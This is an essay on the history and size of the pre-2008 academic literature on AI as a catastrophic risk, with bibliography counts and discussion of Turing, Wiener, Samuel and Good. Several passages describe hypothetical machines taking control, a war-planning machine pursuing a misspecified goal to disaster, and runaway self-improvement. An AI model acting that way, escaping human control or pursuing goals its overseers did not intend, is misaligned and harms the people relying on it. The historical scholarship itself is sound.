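# Academic writing on AI as a global catastrophic risk before 2008, and why it was thought sparse

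## What counts as academic writing on AI catastrophe, and why 2008 is the dividing line

Before about 2008, a small number of mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and independent writers wrote about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a worldwide catastrophe. Their work was scattered across journals, conference volumes, popular magazines, personal web pages and mailing lists. People who later looked for this literature, and some of the people who wrote it, thought there was very little of it. Whether they were right depends partly on how one defines "catastrophe", "AI risk" and "academic", because broad definitions of all three produce a much longer bibliography than strict ones.

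### Catastrophe and its degrees

The usual definition of a global catastrophic risk comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). They loosely defined it as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped it. They deliberately left the boundary between these cases vague, but readers soon treated the higher figures as a threshold. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, already gives them as the definition.

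An existential risk is an especially severe kind of global catastrophic risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk that would, if realized, wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An asteroid impact that left no survivors would qualify, but a Nazi-style empire that ruled the whole world for ten years and then fell would not, because humanity could recover. Scholars still disagree about what should count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The critical essay *Endgame Philosophy* faults Bostrom for a definition so strict that it can exclude mass suffering on a planetary scale. In Bostrom's own AI example, people ask a vastly intelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem,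 and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. That outcome would satisfy most of these definitions.

Nobody had built such a machine, but Bostrom could still list it as a risk because of how he understood probability. In his view, a risk exists as long as people cannot rule out the outcome with what they know. He counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have. By the same reasoning, a hypothetical machine can be listed alongside asteroids and pandemics. But there is no record of past events from which to estimate the risk, so sceptical readers could fairly ask what the estimate rested on.

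### Machines more intelligent than people

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. A machine that could learn chess, then contract law, then French, without a programmer rebuilding it each time, would be an AGI, whereas a program that only plays chess is not, however well it plays.

Superintelligence lies further up the same scale. It is an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field, able to out-argue the best lawyer and out-design the best engineer. The mathematician I. J. Good had earlier used "ultraintelligent machine" for roughly the same thing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design better machines than people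 can. He used "intelligence explosion" for the runaway series that would follow. The hypothesis concerns the pace of self-improvement as well as its possibility. Suppose a program needs a year to write a successor, and each successor needs half the time of the one before it. The intervals are then 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and all the generations arrive within two years, however many there are. If each step instead took longer than the last, because the easy improvements came first, there would be no explosion.

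"Singularity" is the loosest term of the group. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used it for the point at which technology produces intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, gave the example of fellow writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and felt there was a point beyond which they could not imagine the world well enough to set a story there. John von Neumann had spoken of a singularity decades earlier, according to a colleague's paraphrase, but he seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge himself named four routes to his singularity, including close links between people and computers and biological improvement of the human brain. An essay on the singularity may therefore have little to do with AI, so its title alone is not enough reason to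 count it.

Friendly AI is the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals benefit humanity and continue to do so as it changes itself. A medical AI that had rewritten its own program a thousand times would be Friendly if it still aimed to keep its patients alive, but not if it now aimed only to close as many cases as possible. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically. Before 2008, researchers in this field mostly had limited, near-term systems in mind. They might ask, for instance, whether a robot in a nursing home should tell the doctor that a patient has refused a pill. They and the people who worried about superintelligence formed largely separate communities, so a pre-2008 bibliography on the ethics of AI can be long and contain almost nothing about catastrophe.

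### Three claims under one name

"AI risk" can cover the claims that machines will surpass us, that this could be a catastrophe, and that some particular method would prevent it. An author can make the first claim without the other two.

Writers could discuss superintelligent machines without treating them as a catastrophe, even in a book about disasters. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil forecast a singularity in 2045 and was far more optimistic than Vinge about humanity's ability to control what it had made. Good went further and opened his paper with the statement that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, though he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's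 volume on disasters, the astronomer Martin Rees wrote that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need ever make and asked readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to such ideas, but he did not name any harm that the machine would do.

Vinge thought the physical extinction of the human race possible, but he offered no dependable way to prevent it. He doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it weaker, he argued, and competitors would build the unrestricted version. In his work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky tried to say how the goals of such a machine should be designed. A bibliographer who includes everyone who foresaw superhuman machines will therefore list many more names than one who requires an argument about danger, and one who requires a worked-out means of prevention will list fewer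 still.

### Two institutions, and the machines of the time

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit organisation, in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. SIAI published most of the early texts on Friendly AI. It later shifted from building advanced AI to working on the safety problems it would pose, and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including threats from advanced AI. FHI gave the subject its first base in a university.

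The computers of those years gave outsiders little reason to share the worry. AI researchers had originally set out to build thinking machines, but the task "proved more difficult than expected", in the words of the abstract to *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), and they gradually moved to specific problems in narrow domains. In 2007 the computer scientist Stan Franklin still described the field's current focus as highly specialised "narrow AI" in a call for papers, *CFP: Artificial General Intelligence Conference*. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing but play chess. Language programs were similarly limited. Burden and colleagues explain that researchers often trained a language model for a single job, such as translation or judging whether a sentence was favourable, and it did badly at anything else. Neural networks, the technique behind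 the later advances, were already decades old, but better hardware let researchers scale them up only from about 2012. People who knew AI in 2005 through spam filters or chess programs would have needed much persuading that later systems might threaten humanity, and the case had to rest on argument because no existing machine could demonstrate the danger.

### The ladder of venues

How much outside checking an argument received depended on where its author published it. Five kinds of venue make a rough ladder.

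Peer-reviewed journals rank highest. An editor sends the manuscript to specialists, usually anonymous, who may ask for changes or recommend rejection. Reviewed conference papers go through a quicker version of this process, in which a programme committee and its reviewers judge a short text against a deadline, often in a single round. Computer scientists publish much of their serious work at conferences, so in that field a conference paper ranks only slightly below a journal article.

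Academic books and chapters come next. A university press normally takes outside advice before it accepts a book, but the editors of a collection choose the contributors, and some chapters are checked more closely than others. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bostrom and Cirkovic thanked the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of the entire draft. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book quotes *Nature* praising it as a mine of "peer-reviewed information". Baum admired the book but found references missing from several chapters and thought some chapters clearly more authoritative than others.

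Popular books and magazines rank lower. Their editors care whether a text is readable and will sell, and a magazine may also check facts, but no specialist has to approve the argument. Grey literature ranks lowest. It includes reports, manuscripts, web pages and mailing-list posts that appear without review by a journal or academic press. Many writers ask knowledgeable friends to read a draft, but nobody can reject it.

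Some texts fit more than one category. Vinge wrote his essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. NASA included it in a conference publication, and a slightly different version ran in the magazine *Whole Earth Review* that winter, so one bibliographer can file it as a conference paper and another as a magazine article. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, Bostrom described his paper on existential risk as an expanded version of a talk at one of the institute's gatherings and wondered whether it might become a white paper. It was instead published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Oxford's repository marks the article as peer reviewed and lists its publisher as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. "Peer-reviewed journal" evidently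 covers publications of quite different standing, and readers cannot tell from the label alone whether AI specialists had examined the argument.

### Why 2008

Two volumes published in 2008 mark the boundary. The earlier one came out of AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March in cooperation with AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers. The organisers list 49 accepted papers, and in their call for papers, in ConfIDent's *AGI 2008* entry, they said that anonymous reviewers would assess paper quality. IOS Press, an established publisher in AI, issued the proceedings. Most of the papers were technical, but the volume also covered a workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AGI, according to the bookseller's description in Lavoisier's *Artificial general intelligence 2008*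 (2008). Papers on AGI's possible effects on the world now appeared alongside papers on how to build it.

Then, on 3 July, Oxford University Press published Bostrom and Cirkovic's collection. One of its thirteen chapters on particular risks covered AI, and others covered asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars who didn't follow mailing lists could now find the case for AI as a catastrophic risk in a university library and cite it like any other chapter. Baum thought global catastrophic risk was emerging as a field of its own. He also remarked that AI and nanotechnology still lacked "strong institutional research support", so researchers on AI risk gained better places to publish that year but not much funding or many posts.

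The choice of 2008 is still a convenience, and Burden and colleagues divide the history differently. They place one break around 2000, when speculation began to give way to more formal reasoning about AI systems, and another in 2012, with the rise of modern neural networks. Much of the work dated 2008 was also done in earlier years. Bostrom and Cirkovic conceived their book in 2004. Papers for the Memphis conference were due in October 2007, and one of the organisers wrote in *Announcement: Artificial General Intelligence 2008 Conference* that the meeting was a larger and more formal successor to a small workshop in Bethesda in May 2006. It makes more sense to read these 2008 texts as the end of the early literature than as the start of what followed.

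## How small the literature was: reading lists, counts and verdicts

The website for Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume had a reading list, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Literature on GCR* (global catastrophic risk). The list is undated, but its latest entries are from 2008, including that year's World Economic Forum report on global risks and a CERN study of black holes, so the institute probably compiled it that year or soon afterwards. Most of the entries are sorted by hazard. The list has 4 works on artificial intelligence, compared with 16 on asteroids, 13 on biological risks, 10 on nuclear threats, 8 on nanotechnology (not counting a duplicate), 7 on climate change and 3 on supervolcanoes.

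The four AI entries were the magazine version of Vinge's essay on the singularity; Bostrom's 1998 article "How long before superintelligence?"; a 2007 paper on self-improving AI by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro; and Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford volume. Only Bostrom's had appeared in a journal, one on futures studies. The asteroid entries, by comparison, include a paper in *Nature*, an article in *Scientific American*, a doctoral dissertation, and three NASA reports, one written for Congress.

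The figure of four is a little too low, because the Future of Humanity Institute filed three relevant works under other headings. "Why the future doesn't need us", an essay in *Wired* magazine by the computer scientist Bill Joy, is under general works. Bostrom's 2004 chapter on the future of human evolution is under miscellaneous. *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is presumably misfiled under "Animal Extinction", among papers on extinction risk in mammals. Moving these three to the AI heading would give it seven entries, as many as climate change.

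Scholars had written much more about climate change than about AI catastrophe, even though the list has seven entries on climate and four on AI. Two of the climate entries are volumes of the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and each summarizes a large research field. Compilers of a reading list choose what they think a beginner should read, and a hazard with good summaries needs few entries. The institute also did not list all the AI work it knew, since it left out a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI by its own founder, Bostrom. The four AI entries are a selection, and finding out how much else existed requires a list whose compiler tried to include everything.

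### The 2012 bibliography

The nearest thing to such a list is *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, which a contributor posted on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. The latest web access date it records is 7 April 2012. The compiler asked readers to point out omissions. With some exceptions among the earliest sources, a work had to contain "an extended analysis of AI risk", which meant that it discussed either how likely the danger was or what might be done about it. The list excluded most work on machine ethics, admitting an article on that subject only if it explicitly treated AI as an existential risk.

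The bibliography has 82 entries, of which 38 date from 2007 or earlier. Fourteen of these are from before 2000, starting with an 1863 newspaper article by the novelist Samuel Butler, and 24 are from 2000 to 2007. The table sorts the 38 by date and type of publication. Each entry counts once, under the date the compiler gave it. A chapter from an author's own book counts as a book, and a talk that did not appear in a printed volume counts as grey literature.

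| Where it appeared | Before 1970 | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–2007 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Conference volumes and edited collections | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Authors' own books | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Newspapers, magazines, newsletters, an afterword to a novel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grey literature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
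| All | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 38 |

The five journal articles are the most clearly academic part of the literature. Good published one in the *International Journal of Environmental Studies* in 1970, and the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi published "Can robots be moral?" in *Ethics* in 1974. The next appeared 27 years later, in 2001, when the social scientist Perri 6 (formerly David Ashworth) wrote on accountability and power in AI for *Information, Communication & Society*. Bostrom's paper on existential risks followed in 2002, and in 2007 the technologist J. Storrs Hall published an analysis of self-improving AI in *Minds and Machines*. Bostrom's paper appeared online without page numbers. The other four total 67 pages and are spread across environmental studies, ethics, communication research and the philosophy of mind and computing. None appeared in a journal where AI researchers usually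 reported technical results.

Some of the sorting is open to dispute. Four of the grey items are essays that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and co-editor of the AGI-08 proceedings, wrote alone or with a colleague for *Dynamical Psychology*, a self-described journal hosted on his own website. A fifth, by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, appeared in the newsletter of a computer graphics society. Counting all five as journal articles would raise the number of journal articles from five to ten and leave the total at 38.

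University presses published three of the ten books in the table: Moravec's two, and *Catastrophe*, by the American judge Richard Posner. Hibbard's book had a scientific publisher. The compiler listed only one chapter each from the books by Posner, Kurzweil and Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, so the ten entries amount to less than ten books' worth of argument about AI and catastrophe.

Only 24 people wrote the bibliography's 38 items, and seven of them wrote or co-wrote 22. Four of the first six entries are by Good. Between 2000 and 2007, when the subject seems to grow quickly, Bostrom, Goertzel, Hall, Hibbard and Yudkowsky account for 15 of the 24 entries. With so few writers, the yearly totals vary widely. There are no entries for 2006 and seven for 2007, three of them by Hall. Any short stretch of these years is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

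Extending the cutoff to the end of 2008 makes little difference. It adds five entries from the bibliography, including Yudkowsky's chapter and two papers from the Memphis conference, which brings the count to 43.

### What the bibliography missed

A sympathetic insider compiled this list, and insiders know their own circle's work best. The list surprisingly omits Alan Turing's 1951 talk "Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory" and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 *Science* article on the consequences of automation. It also omits a 1994 conference paper on the first law of robotics by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, the philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996), and Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003).

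Adding these five raises the total from 38 to 43 and the number of journal articles from five to six. Some of them would fail the compiler's own test, because Leslie and Rees treat AI as one danger among many, and Weld and Etzioni had ordinary software agents in mind. The additions matter more to the history of the idea than to the size of the literature. Turing and Wiener, two founders of the study of computing and automatic control, raised the worry before Good, who would otherwise seem to be the first after Butler to do so.

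A later survey allows a rough check on how much else is missing from the 2012 bibliography. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, reviewed proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Early in the survey, they cite 18 works to show that many writers think AGI might be a catastrophic or existential risk. Eleven of the 18 date from before 2008, and the bibliography includes nine of those eleven. It omits Wiener's article and *Other Worlds Than Ours*, a 1966 book by C. M. Cade.

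If the bibliography included nine out of every eleven relevant works, its 38 entries imply a total of about 46 (38 × 11 ÷ 9). Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked. The method only works if the two samples are independent, and these two lists aren't, because the 2012 bibliography includes works by Sotala and by Luke Muehlhauser, who helped extensively with the survey. A work that nobody in their circle had heard of would probably be missing from both lists, so 46 is better taken as a minimum. Both lists also consist almost entirely of works in English, so any Russian or Japanese literature on the subject would not show up.

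Three more titles in Sotala and Yampolskiy's references seem to belong. Sam Lehman-Wilzig published "Frankenstein unbound" in the journal *Futures* in 1981, Peter Turney wrote on controlling super-intelligent machines for a Canadian AI periodical in 1991, and Lee McCauley discussed "AI armageddon" in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2007. Adding these and Cade's book brings the total to 47, including eight journal articles, or nine with Turney's. Lehman-Wilzig's article falls within the 27-year gap between Versenyi and Perri 6, but journals had still published very little.

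The survey also omits some works that the bibliography lists, citing 29 of its 38 early works. Two of the nine it leaves out are journal articles, one by Perri 6 and one by Hall. Sotala and Yampolskiy were reviewing proposals and had no obligation to cite everything, so they may have left these articles out as less relevant. But the omission is also consistent with the people most interested in the subject not noticing articles about it, even when they appeared in journals.

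Including or excluding machine ethics papers changes the total far more than adding any forgotten classic would. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite roughly 25 pre-2008 papers on robot and machine ethics, most of which the 2012 compiler deliberately left out. Adding those would bring the count above 70 and make the early literature look respectable in size, but most of them concern limited systems, such as programs that advise on medical ethics, and have little to do with catastrophe.

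By a strict rule, the literature comes to roughly 40 to 50 works, five to ten of them in journals. This count does not measure how good the arguments were, and one careful paper could be worth more than a dozen that only mention the danger.

### What people said about the shortage

The best-known complaint comes from Bostrom, who wrote in his 2002 paper that there was more scholarly work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because biologists who study mating behaviour have written a good deal about dung flies. His complaint also covered existential risks of every kind, although people interested in AI risk can easily read it as a claim about AI in particular.

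Nine years later, Seth Baum came close to saying the opposite. Baum (2011), in *Bibliography*, gathered 115 works on global catastrophic risk (GCR), partly to answer "the concern that there is not a lot of GCR literature". He allowed that what counts as "a lot" is a matter of opinion, but in his experience people often underestimated how much there was, perhaps because they did not realise it was scattered over many places, often disconnected from one another.

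The dates explain some of the disagreement. Of Baum's 115 entries, only 23, or a fifth, predate 2002, when Bostrom made his complaint, and 66 predate 2008. Eight of the 23 early entries are by Leslie. About half of the 23 deal with the doomsday argument, which tries to estimate from probability how long humanity will last and need not mention any particular hazard. So Bostrom's complaint looks fair for its date if he meant studies of existential risk as a category.

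It looks less fair if he meant every study of something that could end civilisation. Baum mostly excluded works on a single hazard, such as an asteroid impact or a nuclear war, and there were plenty of those. The same exclusion makes his list a limited guide to the AI literature, and none of its 115 titles mentions artificial intelligence. Baum's correction therefore applies to catastrophe studies in general and is not evidence that the AI literature was larger than people thought.

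Two later verdicts concern AI more directly. The philosopher David Chalmers complained in a long 2010 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that academics had neglected the singularity. His complaint covers more than danger, since a singularity might turn out well. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, wrote about danger specifically in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), his review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He said that long-term AI risk had previously been "mostly confined to conference papers", wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. He thought Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of them.

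Brundage gave one example of each kind, from 2008, 2012 and 2013, so he may not have had the earlier writing in mind. He was right that little of it was in journals, but conference volumes, collections and books hold only 16 of the 38 works in the table. The largest single group is grey literature, which he doesn't mention. A search limited to the kinds he named would miss more than half of the earlier literature, including Yudkowsky's two long texts on Friendly AI.

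These verdicts are less useful than they appear. The one from before 2008 is about extinction risk in general, and the ones about AI were written after 2008. None of them relies on a published count of works on AI risk. Bostrom, Chalmers and Brundage were also either arguing that their subject deserved more attention or praising a book that filled the gap, so they had little reason to look for forgotten earlier work. Still, the counts support their verdicts, at least for journals.

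### Growth after 2008

*AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists six works from the 1990s, three a year from 2000 to 2007, and seven a year from 2008 to 2011. It also includes five from the first months of 2012 and ten that were forthcoming. Although the list begins in 1863, more than half of its 82 works date from 2008 or later.

One person applied one rule throughout, so these periods are easier to compare than figures from different lists. But a compiler working in 2012 would have found recent papers more easily than old ones, and could find web manuscripts from 2010 that had no equivalent in 1975. Some of the growth also came from two publications. Four of the 2012 entries appeared in one issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the journal that had printed Chalmers's article, and four of the forthcoming papers were chapters for one collection on the singularity.

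The change is clearer in the journals. The entries from 2008 onwards cover a little over four years and include eleven journal articles, published or forthcoming, compared with five from all the years before. One of the eleven was due in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which AI researchers did read.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which went online at the end of 2014, has 314 numbered references. That number isn't directly comparable with the Future of Humanity Institute's four entries, because just under half of the references are from before 2008 and many are not about AI. The survey cites research on the treatment of psychopaths and on the effect of advertising on men's body image, as well as a blog post about a book on flies that Amazon's automatic pricing had pushed above $23 million. Still, by 2014 there were enough proposals for dealing with AGI risk to fill a long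 review and be sorted into dozens of types. The review appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, so the subject did not yet have a fully settled place in academia.

Brundage noted in 2015 that Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for research on keeping advanced AI safe, of which $1.5 million was to go to a centre led by Bostrom.

The best count for the years since then covers catastrophic risk as a whole. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (2024), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and in July 2024 found 3,437. They grouped these by how many references they shared, since papers that cite the same works are usually about the same subject, and removed groups that used "existential risk" in another sense, such as those about a patient's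 illness. The remaining literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, an average increase of over 20 per cent a year. It dipped in 2020, which they think may reflect researchers turning to COVID-19. AI was the largest group devoted to a particular hazard, with climate change close behind.

These figures cannot simply be extended to the years before 2008. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in its present sense in 2002, and Jehn and colleagues note that "global catastrophic risk" was not in general use before 2008. A search for these phrases will miss Good's 1965 paper and Vinge's essay, regardless of what Good and Vinge wrote about human survival. Jehn and colleagues warn that the literature relevant to such risks is much larger than the literature that uses the terms.

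Such a search can miss a lot, as the figures for 2010 suggest. Jehn and colleagues found around 10 documents from that year on all hazards combined, while the 2012 bibliography lists 11 on AI alone. Six of the 11 are institute reports, unpublished manuscripts or blog posts, which a catalogue of scholarly works covers poorly. A database search that finds so few documents for 2010, when the vocabulary already existed, is bound to do worse for the 1990s, so there is no substitute for going through the texts from those years.

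## Essays by mathematicians and computer scientists, 1951 to 2000

### Turing's two broadcasts

In 1951 Alan Turing gave two talks on BBC radio about whether machines could think. He gave one, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), on 15 May in a series on automatic calculating machines, and the BBC repeated it on 3 July. In it he mainly wanted to show that it was not unreasonable to describe digital computers as brains. He gave the other, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme from Manchester on which a panel debated the guest's talk. There he questioned the common view that nobody can make a machine that will think for them.

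Each talk discusses danger in roughly one paragraph. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept such machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this to pigs or rats overtaking humanity, which troubles nobody because it would take millions of years. He thought that if machines overtook humanity at all, they would almost certainly do so within the next thousand years.

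Turing went further in *A Heretical Theory*, arguing that thinking machines would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he wrote, as Samuel Butler had imagined in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing did not describe what the machines would do with that control or how anyone might prevent it.

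Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant his predictions seriously. Jack Copeland, who edited a standard collection of Turing's papers, dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff". In *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that he was mocking people who feared intelligent machines. She takes his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign of irony, and points out that he made fun of the optimists too, remarking that a sonnet written by a machine would be best appreciated by another machine. She also notes that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", and that in 1952 he thought no computer would pass his test for thinking for at least 100 years.

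Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he had a serious purpose. On this account, Turing's target was intellectuals who feared for their standing, and he really believed that machines could surpass them. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. In his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, for example, Turing called it the "heads in the sand" objection to say that thinking machines would be so dreadful that people should hope they are impossible.

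Gonçalves has the better evidence. Proudfoot combines the mention of *Erewhon* with the comparison with pigs and rats, but they come from different broadcasts, so the first cannot show that the second was a joke. Turing had also made much the same comparison in a 1948 technical report, where he called the possibility that another animal species might supersede humanity "indisputable". When he called the danger remote, he added in the same sentence that it "is certainly something which can give us anxiety".

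But Turing could have sincerely expected machines to overtake people without dreading it. Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped that machines would take some power away from the educated elite. The broadcasts are therefore good evidence that he foresaw machines more intelligent than people, but not that he was warning of a catastrophe.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener's warning was much more explicit. He adapted *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. It fills four pages of *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. About two-fifths of the text explains how machines play games, and most of the rest discusses how a machine might do harm.

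Wiener used a checkers program to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People who believed this also tended to assume that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces gained and how freely they can move, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. A program that learns also stops from time to time to review the record of earlier games and work out which weights would have best matched the games it won. If it often lost with plenty of pieces that were unable to move, it might give less weight to the number of pieces and more to mobility.

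After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such game-playing programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The programmer had chosen the factors and the learning method, but not the final weights. Wiener concluded that the programs had escaped "completely effective control".

Wiener also argued that even if people might eventually be able to understand any machine, they could easily understand it too late. To prevent a disaster, operators need a way to stop the machine and need to know that they should use it. Wiener compared operators without that knowledge to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unwanted bottles before learning that he should have stopped production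 six months earlier.

Wiener's one example on the scale of a global catastrophe was a learning machine in charge of starting a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a policy that counted as a win under those rules but destroyed the nation. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interfere with must make certain that they have given it the purpose they want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

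Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out nothing that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. Newspapers also covered the dispute, and some presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

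Samuel was right that his program had no will, and Wiener had invited the objection by making claims that do not follow from a checkers program that adjusts its own weights. Wiener had credited machines with originality, compared them to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters, and written that Butler's catastrophe, in which machines rule people, was coming "nearer and nearer".

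Wiener's point about purposes, however, does not depend on machines having a will. The machines in the bottle factory do exactly what their owner told them to do. The problem starts with Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer can approve of a goal, and of every rule for pursuing it, without foreseeing what they will lead to. Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but it does not address the fear that they will obey bad instructions.

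Wiener established that a program could outplay its author by methods the author had not specified, but not that disaster was likely. A factory owner would probably check his warehouse within six months, and a government could refuse to let a machine start a war. The danger depended on how much control people gave such machines, and Wiener had no evidence about that. He wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, but did not explain how to achieve this.

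Neither man persuaded the other. Two years later Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand if people did not take a realistic attitude. He blamed the danger mainly on intellectual laziness.

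Samuel (1981) returned to the subject in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. He accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified". Samuel preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". But a badly chosen purpose, carried out too fast for anyone to correct it, fits that description well, so the two men were closer than Samuel supposed. Wiener's alarm was also not entirely new in 1960. Vice quotes an earlier essay in which he warned that any independence people give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

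### Good and the intelligence explosion

The mathematician John von Neumann came close to the idea of an intelligence explosion before Good did. In lectures in 1949, he said that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that above some critical level of complexity the process could become "explosive", with each automaton building a more capable one. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, his 2012 LessWrong timeline of early ideas about AI risk.

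Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, applied the idea to intelligence in a 1959 lecture on perceptrons, an early type of learning machine. He said that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Yudkowsky would try to work out this kind of remedy four decades later.

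Good's better-known paper, from 1965, was a chapter in volume 6 of the computing annual *Advances in Computers*. It grew out of talks he gave to a conference on biocommunications in October 1962 and to engineers in January 1963, according to a note by Good that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The paper's argument can be set out in five steps.

1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
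2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself, since people designed it.
4. Each new machine can improve on the one before, by enough and quickly enough for the gains to build up.
5. There is an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence is left far behind.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are conclusions. An article in Gizmodo calls Good's argument "a simple and elegant proof", but Good did not state step 4, which is the weakest step. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5, and so on. The total gain will never reach 20 points, no matter how many redesigns there are or how quickly they happen. If every redesign adds 10 points, there is no such limit. Good gave no reason to expect steady or growing gains,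 although he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Better designs might also have to wait for factories, materials and tests, which greater intelligence would not always speed up.

Most readers in 1965 probably found step 1 more doubtful. But Good only needed to suppose that such a machine existed to ask what would happen next. A sceptic about step 4 can accept that assumption and still reject the intelligence explosion.

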